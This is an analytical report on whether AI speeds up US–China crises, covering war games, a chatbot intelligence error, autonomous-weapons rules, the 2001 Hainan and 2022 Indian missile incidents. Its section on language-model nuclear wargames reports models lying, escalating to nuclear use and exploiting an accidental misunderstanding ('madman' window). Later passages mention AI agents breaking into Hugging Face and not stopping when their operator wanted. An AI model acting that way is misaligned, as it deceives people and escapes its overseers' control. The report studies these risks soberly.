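RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Judging by the list of moves, other factors seem to have mattered at least as much. The Americans did not understand the lone destroyer's purpose. China attacked unmanned targets because doing so seemed to carry little risk. The Japanese and American players themselves decided to sink the submarine. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

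In RAND's analysis, escalation is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. China came closest to this arrangement in the game. Japan and the United States mostly had people make the decisions and put machines in the line of fire, which was safer but let China choose when to escalate. A military that keeps people in charge may therefore be at a disadvantage during the fighting. RAND called its study exploratory, and one game with one set of players can't show how often such a crisis would end this way.

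CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports later crisis games, which CSIS ran in 2023 as a randomised trial. Players saw about the same risk of escalation whichever side was ahead in AI. This is mildly reassuring about how leaders view an AI rival, but the games did not test a fast exchange of fire.

The Center for a New American Security and Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran a game about large drone fleets in the South China Sea, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024). In the game, set six years in the future, an American carrier group supported the Philippines against China. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argues that existing safety rules often don't fit uncrewed vessels. Some rules require lookouts, which these vessels cannot have. Remote control does not fully solve this, because an operator on shore perceives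 much less than a crew would, even when the radio link works.

In the autumn of 2025 the journalist Joshua Keating played a Chinese general in another Hoover game, which he describes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). During a crisis over Taiwan, a naval commander asked to switch on an AI system to coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. It had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's team approved it on condition that a person gave the final order to fire. A few days later the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed several people.

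The malfunction was scripted into the game, so it is not evidence of how often such systems fail. It is more informative that every group kept a human in the loop, however bad the crisis became. This fits Michael Horowitz's argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders want to control escalation themselves and dislike limiting their own options. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that some predictions of automated war therefore assume leaders will act against their own interests. However, the players were American congressional staff and policy specialists in a conference room, and real commanders under missile attack might choose differently.

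### AI in recent wars

Armed forces now use AI in combat every day, mostly to find targets. Maven Smart System, an American program that combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors, has helped the United States pass dozens of possible Russian targets a day to Ukraine, according to Keating. Israel used the Lavender system to identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza, and some reports put its error rate at around 10 per cent. American forces used Maven and Anthropic's Claude widely while bombing Iran in 2026. An American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 175 people, most of them children, but it is unclear whether AI helped choose the target.

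In these examples, AI sped up one side's choice of targets, often against a much weaker opponent. They provide little evidence of how two automated forces would react to each other. Faster targeting also has not reliably made wars shorter or more successful. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that air power failed against Iran even with AI's help.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a closer comparison. Keating thinks it was probably the first conflict between nuclear-armed rivals in which both used weapons with AI features. It lasted four days and ended in a ceasefire. False information, some of it AI-generated, spread widely on social media and pushed both countries towards more aggressive positions, so AI added to the danger. But there was no flash war, and the two governments had time to stop fighting.

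The nearest thing to a US–China case happened in spring 2026, when an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to prepare an intelligence report. It wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's account, relayed in the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), American forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation when officials found the mistake. One person told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds that armed troops were planning to board and that military aircraft were already in the air.

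CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. If the sources are right, the system failed in an ordinary way, without any weapon acting by itself. Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that the error happened under direct human supervision. The type of operation probably helped, because troops need time to reach and board a ship, and somebody used that time to check. An automatic weapon acting on the same false report might have left no time to do so.

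### Weapon speed and decision speed

Better software can't make a ship sail much faster. The table gives rough times for covering 100 kilometres, a little less than the width of the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest point.

| What travels | Approximate speed | Time to cover 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | 55 km/h | Nearly 2 hours |
| Propeller-driven drone | 300 km/h | 20 minutes |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 900 km/h | About 7 minutes |
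| Hypersonic missile | 6,000 km/h | About 1 minute |
| Radio signal | Speed of light | Less than a thousandth of a second |

When most of the delay comes from movement, the speed of the weapons limits how fast the conflict moves. If a fleet needs two days to arrive, software that plans its attack in a second instead of an hour makes little difference to the other side's leaders, who still have most of the two days to decide what to do.

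A flash war is most plausible when the weapons are already within range or don't need to travel, because decision speed then limits how fast the conflict moves. This applies to cyberattacks, radar jamming and lasers, and to warships following each other a few kilometres apart. A subsonic missile covers five kilometres in 20 seconds, so if a captain usually takes a minute to decide, automating the decision makes the exchange much faster.

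A single clash may start fast and then slow down. Drones and ships near Taiwan might destroy everything within reach in a few minutes. The pace would then drop until more forces arrived, which could take hours or days, and leaders would get some decision time back. Long-range missiles would reduce this slowdown, because launchers on land could join the fight without moving. The lull would also be much less useful if the first few minutes had killed hundreds of people.

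Software can sometimes reduce warning time by assigning a target to a closer weapon. Stephen Herzog, a nuclear weapons scholar, gave Keating an example in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed missile from thousands of kilometres away. The launch fails, and an AI system reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. China's leaders might then have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether the attack is nuclear.

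Nuclear missiles fired between continents take around half an hour to arrive. A government that expects its submarines to survive gains little by retaliating before the warheads land, and if it does so it could be responding to a false alarm. More sensors and better software might even give it more time to decide, by ruling out false alarms sooner.

That reasoning is weaker for a government that expects to lose its nuclear forces. Horowitz thinks that if AI speeds up conventional war, some leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision. They might then plan to launch on warning, or authorise local commanders in advance to fire. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that a rapid American victory over Taiwan could put pressure on China to use nuclear weapons right away. Leaders would feel they had to decide sooner, even though missile flight times would be unchanged.

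### What American and Chinese rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Besides "appropriate" human judgement, it requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before forces use them. If a weapon can't complete an attack as its commander intended, it must stop or get input from an operator. Garamone (2023) notes in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise or operate these weapons must also follow the law of war and their own rules of engagement.

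The directive's most important exception for a fast clash is for local defence. Weapons that protect a crewed ship or a base against a sudden attack do not need the senior review if a person supervises them. That is reasonable, since there is no time for a meeting when a missile is 20 seconds away. But those weapons are the most likely to be active when American and Chinese ships meet, and realistic tests still cannot include China's actual software.

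The directive also covers weapons rather than the software that advises people about targets. Neither the chatbot in the 2026 ship incident nor the fictional EARS was a weapon. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Outsiders cannot easily judge how the current rule works in practice. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has applied the directive to, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

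The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update that would "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) objected to any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their own judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. The 90-day deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update.

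In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would set a minimum by writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A future defence secretary could not remove the phrase by changing the directive. But the draft keeps the flexible word "appropriate", so it would not settle how long a supervisor needs to intervene.

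At United Nations talks in 2018, China surprised other countries by supporting a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which the United States opposed. But China proposed to ban only their use, not their development, and it defined them very narrowly. Its working paper for the talks listed five features, including that no human intervenes during the task and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside that definition, however quickly it fired.

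In a 2022 paper, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. This resembles having a human on the loop and has the same weakness in a fast exchange. Such papers are diplomatic statements, not orders to Chinese commanders. In 2018, Price and colleagues thought it was unclear whether China's armed forces had an internal policy like the American directive.

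The two governments agree more clearly about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The United States also addressed the subject in its defence law for 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Neither step covers conventional weapons, which may be hard to distinguish from nuclear ones in a fast clash. Some Chinese missiles can carry either kind of warhead, and American analysts watching a launch might not know which kind a missile was carrying.

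## Whether AI advice gives leaders more time or less

After a missile launch is detected, a leader needs to know where the missile is heading before deciding what to do, and may have more time to think if AI can work this out faster. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) makes this case for early-warning systems. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds that AI could improve how these systems verify and present what they detect.

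AI already saves a lot of time in targeting. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut the time it needed to target accurately by a factor of 100, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). A 20-person team using Maven performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff.

But time for judgement also depends on when leaders think they have to decide. Suppose they have 30 minutes and their staff need 12 of them to assess a warning, which leaves 18 for judgement. AI that cuts the assessment to two minutes leaves 28. But if they expect the other side to have the same AI and act sooner, and so feel they must decide within ten minutes, they have eight minutes for judgement, ten fewer than without the AI.

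The time leaders gain from faster AI analysis is fairly secure when they are waiting for a missile to land, because its flight time stays the same even if both sides have better software. The gain is much less secure when the deadline is a guess about the rival's next move. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to attack. Better analysis can also reveal opportunities, which CSIS counts as a bargaining advantage, but leaders may hurry to use an opportunity that could soon disappear.

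AI could slow fact-finding. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could flood decision-makers with information during a crisis. Kempkey and colleagues think AI-generated disinformation could also damage the information governments need to calm a crisis, but that better warning tools might offset this.

Some of the best-known nuclear false alarms ended well because somebody waited. In Anderson, Keating and Patja (2026), *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating*, Keating describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, held off telling his superiors when his system reported an American missile launch. The "launch" was light reflecting off clouds. When Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a night-time report of a Soviet launch, he held off waking Carter for a few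 minutes, and waking him proved unnecessary. Better software might have caught both errors sooner, but it might also have made a false report so convincing that nobody waited.

### Language models facing a deadline

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and they could lie.

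Payne scored the options on a scale that the models could not see. Nuclear alerts and similar signals start at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of strategic nuclear strikes at 850. Full nuclear war is 1,000.

Twelve games had a deadline, a turn on which the crisis would end, and nine did not. The table's win and loss counts exclude the three games in which a model played against a copy of itself.

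| Model | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, deadline | Median peak escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | About 850 in both |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | Varied widely between games |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 175 without a deadline, 900 with one |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. These percentages come from only a few games, one in six and eight in eight if both sides of its game against itself count. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign, writing that it wanted to "force a halt before Turn 20". Claude escalated about as far with or without a deadline, so deadlines do not affect every model in the same way.

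Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. A model facing the fall of its government on turn 20 may be reacting to that threat as well as to the deadline. The deadline also limited the number of turns, and Payne did not test how models behave when they have less time to think on each one. A limit on turns is still close to Hermann's idea of decision time, but it provides little evidence about the effects of haste.

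The absence of concessions may matter more for diplomacy. Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. An adviser like this would have been little help to Prueher in 2001, when a letter that gave each side part of what it wanted resolved the crisis.

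The games also included accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the model whose choice was replaced was told. Models sometimes tried to exploit the misunderstanding instead of clearing it up. GPT-5.2 once reasoned that its accident had opened a "madman" window, because its opponent might now think it unpredictable.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the alarming headlines that followed. Other games have gone differently. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players faced a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries and avoided war for several turns, although they did stage nuclear demonstrations. This result surprised League and Dawson, so they raised the stakes. They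 conclude that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

### The same question asked five times

In the largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models for advice on single decisions. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country was deciding. They put every version to the models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

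In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended use in less than 2 per cent of answers. Across all the models, the combined rate was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States.

The same model often gave different advice when asked again. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that the advice varied. Asking five times could reveal this, but the officer might then have to explain the conflicting answers to a president, which would use up some of the time the model had saved.

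Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the nuclear rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT and GLM, with no significant increase for the other five models. But the added sentences didn't set a time limit, so the benchmark doesn't measure the effect of having less time.

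The models also had to choose from a fixed list, which left out private messages to the other side, consulting allies and asking for more information, the main ways a real government buys time. When the researchers allowed "none of the above" for a small sample, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Most of the alternatives the models suggested were close to something on the list, often with conditions attached. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether a model is more aggressive than the officials it would advise.

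In an earlier game, described in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleagues at Stanford had 214 national security experts play through a fictional US–China crisis, and compared their decisions with those of language models playing the same roles. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, according to Jensen and colleagues. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to its decisions. An official who used such a model to predict how a particular Chinese leader would react might therefore get an answer that isn't specific to that leader.

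Keating reports in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that other researchers have got less escalatory advice from AI models by changing their instructions. This suggests that some of the aggression can be fixed, but someone would have to do so before a crisis and check that the fix held under pressure.

### How people use a machine's advice

No government has said that it will let a language model decide on war, so how people respond to AI advice matters at least as much as the advice. People can trust a machine too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion).

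Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer after receiving it.

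The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. They switched more often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they heard that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to them. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials.

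This is encouraging about military training, although the two groups took the test three years apart and the cadets were better at the task to begin with. The time limits put pressure on everyone, so Kahn and colleagues' comparison of cadets with civilians does not show how time pressure itself affects decisions. Identifying an aircraft is also much easier than judging whether a foreign government wants a war.

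One medical experiment did vary how much time people had. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimates. Each time, they did half of the images under a time limit.

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). An expert who first estimated 40 per cent, saw the AI's estimate of 60 and settled on 50 would score 0.5. Reliance was higher with a time limit, and the difference was statistically significant, but the experts still gave slightly more weight to their own first estimates than to the AI's. In about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more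 common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Some of the experts' shift towards the AI's advice may have been ordinary inconsistency between two attempts weeks apart. The AI also improved their overall accuracy and offset some of the harm of hurrying. Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether people rely on automation more or less under time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the system and whether users are accountable for the result.

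Better systems may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Leaders might therefore find it harder to question a wrong assessment from a warning system that had been right for ten years than from one with a mixed record.

Distrust can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. People may also ignore advice. In realistic battlefield simulations run by the Australian Army Research Centre, participants did not always take the AI's information into account.

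### Crisis games with human players

Commanders have asked for AI to advise them in a crisis, drawing on the results of war games, according to Futurism. Schneider's games at the Hoover Institution are closer to that setting than a test with pictures of aircraft. In the game Keating played, his team switched on the Chinese navy's AI partly to save seconds during an attack, then gave up some of those seconds by keeping a human in the loop.

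The game cannot show whether AI advice gives leaders more time, because every team faced the same scenario and had the same AI available. It does show how people might weigh speed against control.

*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, compared a human team with an AI team, each playing the US National Security Council during a Taiwan crisis. The human team acted more aggressively early on. It escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told Beijing that an attack on an American satellite was an act of war, although it decided not to fight for two small islands near the Chinese coast. China backed down. The AI team was more cautious, and in its game China invaded Taiwan.

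One game for each team proves very little, but it is a reason not to judge AI advice only by how aggressive it is. Cautious advice can also end badly if the other side takes caution for weakness.

*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) argues that most of what people think they know about AI in nuclear decisions comes from theory and historical analogy. Rautenbach wants researchers to run the same game many times, changing only whether the players have AI support. To learn about decision time, they would also have to vary how long the players have to decide. Until somebody does this with experienced officials, the best direct evidence on time pressure comes from research on people assessing tumour cells.

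### What faster analysis would have changed in 2001

The Hainan crisis is a good test of the claim that faster analysis helps, because much of its timetable is known. The right-hand column gives a judgement of what AI could have done, assuming both governments had it.

| What took time in 2001 | Would faster analysis have helped? |
|---|---|
| Beijing received five different reports from Hainan | Yes, if the military had shared its original data |
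| Beijing took about three days to settle on a plan | Partly, because leaders also had to agree on what they wanted |
| Prueher and Zhou argued over fault for two days | Probably not much, because they were also arguing about why the plane was there |
| The two sides looked for acceptable wording | AI could have suggested phrases, but not accepted them |
| Beijing took days to accept a nearly finished letter | Very little |
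| The Chinese public mourned the pilot | No |

If AI had eliminated the two-day argument over fault in 2001 and nothing else had changed, the crew would still have waited about eight days for their release instead of ten. In 1999, the United States took 39 days to explain the embassy bombing, and AI could surely have helped to find the outdated address sooner. But China rejected the explanation, and probably would have done so even if it had come within an hour.

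A language model can translate "very sorry" into Chinese almost instantly. But the phrase was useful because it was ambiguous, and a clear translation might have made the agreement harder to reach.

Lack of information did cause some of the delay. Swaine writes in his manual for the Quincy Institute that the information reaching China's leaders in 2001 was probably limited and distorted, and that this delayed their decisions. AI that compared radar tracks, radio recordings and the five reports might have shown within an hour that the official story was doubtful, but somebody would still have had to tell the leadership that the military was wrong.

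Faster analysis could also give the military more influence over civilian leaders. Swaine thinks the Chinese military can still influence a crisis by delivering its intelligence quickly and having plans ready, which may limit civilian leaders' options. If AI lets the military produce a detailed account in ten minutes, that account may become the official position before the Foreign Ministry has seen any evidence. Something similar happened in 2001, when China's state news agency blamed the American plane on the first day.

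Speeding up only one part of the process would create a further problem. Washington might finish its analysis within an hour of a collision and then wait another eleven hours for a meeting because Beijing was still deciding what to say. American officials would spend more of the day with a firm view of what had happened and no reply from Beijing. Swaine's warning that Americans tend to read Chinese silence as hostility would then matter more than it did in 2001.

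AI advice is more likely to save useful time when leaders are waiting for a fact that both sides would accept. In the Hugging Face case, the companies needed to know whose agents had broken in, and they had no reason to dispute the answer once they had it. Using AI before a crisis may also help. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that the most stabilising use of advanced AI may be to explore how different choices could lead to escalation. Officials can do this while they still have time to notice if AI gives different answers to the same question.

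## Whether a slow settlement can follow a fast incident

In April 2001 the American ambassador in Beijing waited about twelve hours for a meeting. An automated attack could do a great deal in that time. CrowdStrike found that criminal intruders take half an hour on average to get beyond the first machine. Price and colleagues' fictional war lasts about two hours, from the collision at sea to the end of the fighting. In 1999 the two presidents did not speak until six and a half days after the incident, which is longer than OpenAI's agents spent attacking Hugging Face.

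The 2001 incident was over within half an hour and little got worse during the silence that followed, so the comparison is less damning than it looks. Writers on AI and crises disagree about whether governments could safely wait as long again.

### Three views of what speed changes

Tshilidzi Marwala, the most pessimistic, argues in a United Nations University article that as the gap between a system's forecast and its action shrinks towards zero, the usual opportunities for diplomacy and de-escalation disappear. He imagines a conflict that begins with AI on drones or ships, passes through central computers, and ends with weapons that nobody can correct in flight, "all faster than a human diplomat can pick up a phone". He adds that diplomacy is deliberately slow because governments need time to weigh consequences and build legitimacy. If he is right, quicker diplomats would not help much,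 since software would already have made the decisions they hoped to influence.

Marwala's argument depends on governments letting software act on its own forecasts. A June 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers argues that they will not do this with nuclear weapons, because political leaders trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

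This supports the more hopeful view that a slow political stage follows even a very fast incident. Somebody still has to decide whether to retaliate, apologise or pay, and the Hainan collision shows that this can take days. But the evidence is mostly about nuclear weapons, and leaders do delegate some other decisions. Navies, for example, have let guns fire automatically at incoming missiles for decades. According to the commentary itself, AI-enabled hypersonic weapons are likely to cut the time for judging a nuclear warning from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

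Freeman and McFarland would say the problem was that Beijing didn't want to talk, even though the two governments already had telephone lines and often had hours or days to use them. Beijing regards crisis hotlines as a distraction from what it sees as the root cause of instability, Washington's refusal to accept the legitimacy of China's political system and its "core interests".

Freeman and McFarland also cite two Chinese scholars, who describe obstacles to openness that a faster telephone line would not remove. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, while China is weaker than the United States and cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance.

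*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written just after the September summit, calls for Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking". The summit produced no formal AI agreement, but ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that, besides the AI incident channel, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

All three views could be right about the same crisis. Marwala focuses on the incident, the AI Frontiers commentary focuses on the decision to go to war, and Freeman and McFarland focus on the first contact between the governments. Their disagreement matters most when damage continues while the governments are silent. The reluctance to talk that Freeman and McFarland describe would then make the problem Marwala describes worse.

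### An illustrative calculation

Suppose two automated systems keep reacting to each other until the governments make contact or an automatic pause stops them. If each exchange has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious escalation, the chance of getting through *n* exchanges safely is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance of at least one serious escalation is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Pace | What ends the exchanges | Number of exchanges | Chance of serious escalation | The same, if the risk per exchange is 0.1% |
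|---|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | Contact after 12 hours | 12 | About 11% | About 1% |
| One a minute | Contact after 12 hours | 720 | Over 99% | About 51% |
| One a minute | Contact after 1 hour | 60 | About 45% | About 6% |
| One a minute | A pause after ten exchanges | 10 | About 10% | About 1% |

The 1 per cent is invented, and nobody has the data to replace it with a real figure. The last column shows how much the results depend on it. The order of the rows, which is the only useful result in the table, hardly changes when the figure does.

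Real exchanges are also not independent, although the formula assumes they are. Once one side has lost a ship, the next exchange is probably more dangerous than the last. The next exchange can also be less dangerous, if two systems get stuck in a harmless loop. Suppose half of all pairs of systems can never escalate, and the other half have a 2 per cent risk per exchange. The average risk at the first exchange is still 1 per cent, but the total risk of escalation after 720 exchanges is about 50 per cent instead of over 99. With a pause after ten exchanges, the total is still about 9 per cent.

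In every version, the risk depends on the number of exchanges before something stops them. In the best-known attempts to reach China's military since 2008, the quickest conversation came after about a day, so contact within an hour would be a great improvement. At one exchange a minute, though, it would still leave nearly even odds of serious escalation. To cut the risk to 10 per cent by talking, the governments would have to make contact within about ten minutes at that rate, or within ten seconds at one exchange a second.

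A pause that begins after a set number of exchanges works equally well at any pace, and it can begin before anyone reaches the other government. Whether it also stops the other side's system depends on how that system reacts.

The calculation also favors diplomacy by assuming that the exchanges end as soon as the governments talk. OpenAI's agents did not stop immediately when the company wanted them to.

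### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It was very likely a BrahMos, a supersonic missile that India developed with Russia. The accident involved two nuclear-armed rivals and a very fast weapon launched without an order to attack, though it was not a test of AI.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022), Pakistan's air force detected the missile at 18:43:43, while it was still over India near Sirsa. The missile crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near Mian Channu in Pakistan at 18:50:29, damaging property but hurting nobody. The tracked flight lasted 6 minutes and 46 seconds.

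Pakistan may have missed the start of the missile's flight. Indian officials said the missile came from near the Ambala air base, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first saw it. At nearly three times the speed of sound, it would have covered that distance in about three minutes.

It is unclear whether anyone could have stopped the missile after launch. The Federation of American Scientists found no sign that the BrahMos has a self-destruct mechanism. Frank O'Donnell, a specialist on South Asian nuclear risks, thinks the Indian managers had plenty of time to order it to destroy itself (South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* (2022)), but he was describing how staff supervise a planned test, and this launch was not a planned test.

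#### Two days without an explanation

India could have reported the missile to Pakistan by hotline but apparently did not. The hotline connects the heads of military operations of the Indian and Pakistani armies, who had used it thirteen months earlier, in February 2021, to renew a ceasefire. They had also promised to use it to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding", according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024).

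Pakistan's military told the press about the missile on 10 March. India first commented publicly the next day, calling the accident "deeply regrettable" and blaming a technical malfunction (DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022)).

Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, contrasts this delay with a 2005 agreement under which the two countries notify each other of missile tests, but that agreement covers only ballistic missiles. Christopher Clary, in War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, points to a more relevant agreement from 1991, which requires each country to investigate any accidental violation of the other's airspace and report the results "without delay".

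Clary suggests that India may have hoped Pakistan wouldn't notice the missile or find its debris. Or India may not have known where the missile went, since the defence minister told parliament that officials "later learnt" that it had landed in Pakistan. If so, India knew less about the missile's course than Pakistan did. OpenAI was in a similar position after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

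Indian officers did act quickly to shut down their missile systems so that no more missiles could launch, according to Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). It seems that nobody told Pakistan, though this was probably the most reassuring fact available that evening.

#### Why Pakistan held back

Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested something was wrong. Neither country's military responded to Bloomberg's questions. Clary relays media accounts that Pakistan dropped the idea of retaliating after inspecting the crash site and finding no meaningful damage.

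O'Donnell lists signs that could have pointed to an accident, all of which Pakistani officials could check without India's help. India had fired only one missile, and Pakistan could have judged that it carried no warhead. There was no sign of other Indian military movements or unusual communications.

Pakistan also had its forces on peacetime rules. Its officials said they did not try to shoot the missile down because "the measures in place in times of war" are different. An automatic system set to answer any incoming missile with one of Pakistan's own would have fired before anyone could examine the crash site.

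The wider situation also helped keep the accident from becoming a crisis. The Stimson Center notes that the ceasefire was holding, Pakistan was paying more attention to its Afghan border, and India was busy with its border with China. Pakistan's military spokesman also said he was not attributing any intent to India, and left India to explain.

After the incident, Pakistan suspended flights for nearly six hours, and its frontline bases reportedly stayed on alert until the afternoon of 14 March, almost three days after India's statement.

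#### What would have changed in a crisis

The accident fits the hopeful view quite well. Diplomats could not have done anything in seven minutes, but they didn't need to, because Pakistan's leaders still had time to decide afterwards. The accident also gives Freeman and McFarland some support. India had a working hotline and had recently promised to use it, but even a habit of talking may not be enough when the caller has something embarrassing to report.

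But much of Pakistan's evidence depended on the calm. In February 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir, the two countries had bombed each other's territory and Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot. Insiders said India had "primed" missile batteries and told Pakistan so, according to the US Institute of Peace (USIP). Prime Minister Narendra Modi later boasted that India had 12 missiles ready. During the fighting, an Indian air defence unit panicked and shot down an Indian helicopter, killing all six people aboard.

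If the BrahMos had flown into Pakistan that week, a single missile would have looked much less like an accident. Pakistan would have seen Indian forces moving, picked up a great deal of military communication, and been expecting an attack. A Chinese or American commander near Taiwan would have the same difficulty recognizing an accident if an autonomous weapon misfired during a standoff.

India's first explanation was also misleading. It announced a technical malfunction, but within weeks officials were blaming human error. In March 2024 its air force told a Delhi court that a crew had left missiles connected to the equipment that could fire them and had ignored warnings, according to The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*. On the first evening, India could have told Pakistan only that nobody had ordered the launch and that no more missiles were coming.

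### Four kinds of incident

These cases can be sorted by two of the questions that determine decision time: whether the harm continues while the governments are silent, and whether anyone can reverse it afterwards.

| | The harm is largely reversible | The harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| It stops by itself, or the victim stops it | The stranded plane in 2001; the 2022 missile's damage to property; the Hugging Face break-in after containment | The deaths in Belgrade in 1999; the Chinese pilot's death in 2001; an autonomous weapon that misfires once and kills sailors |
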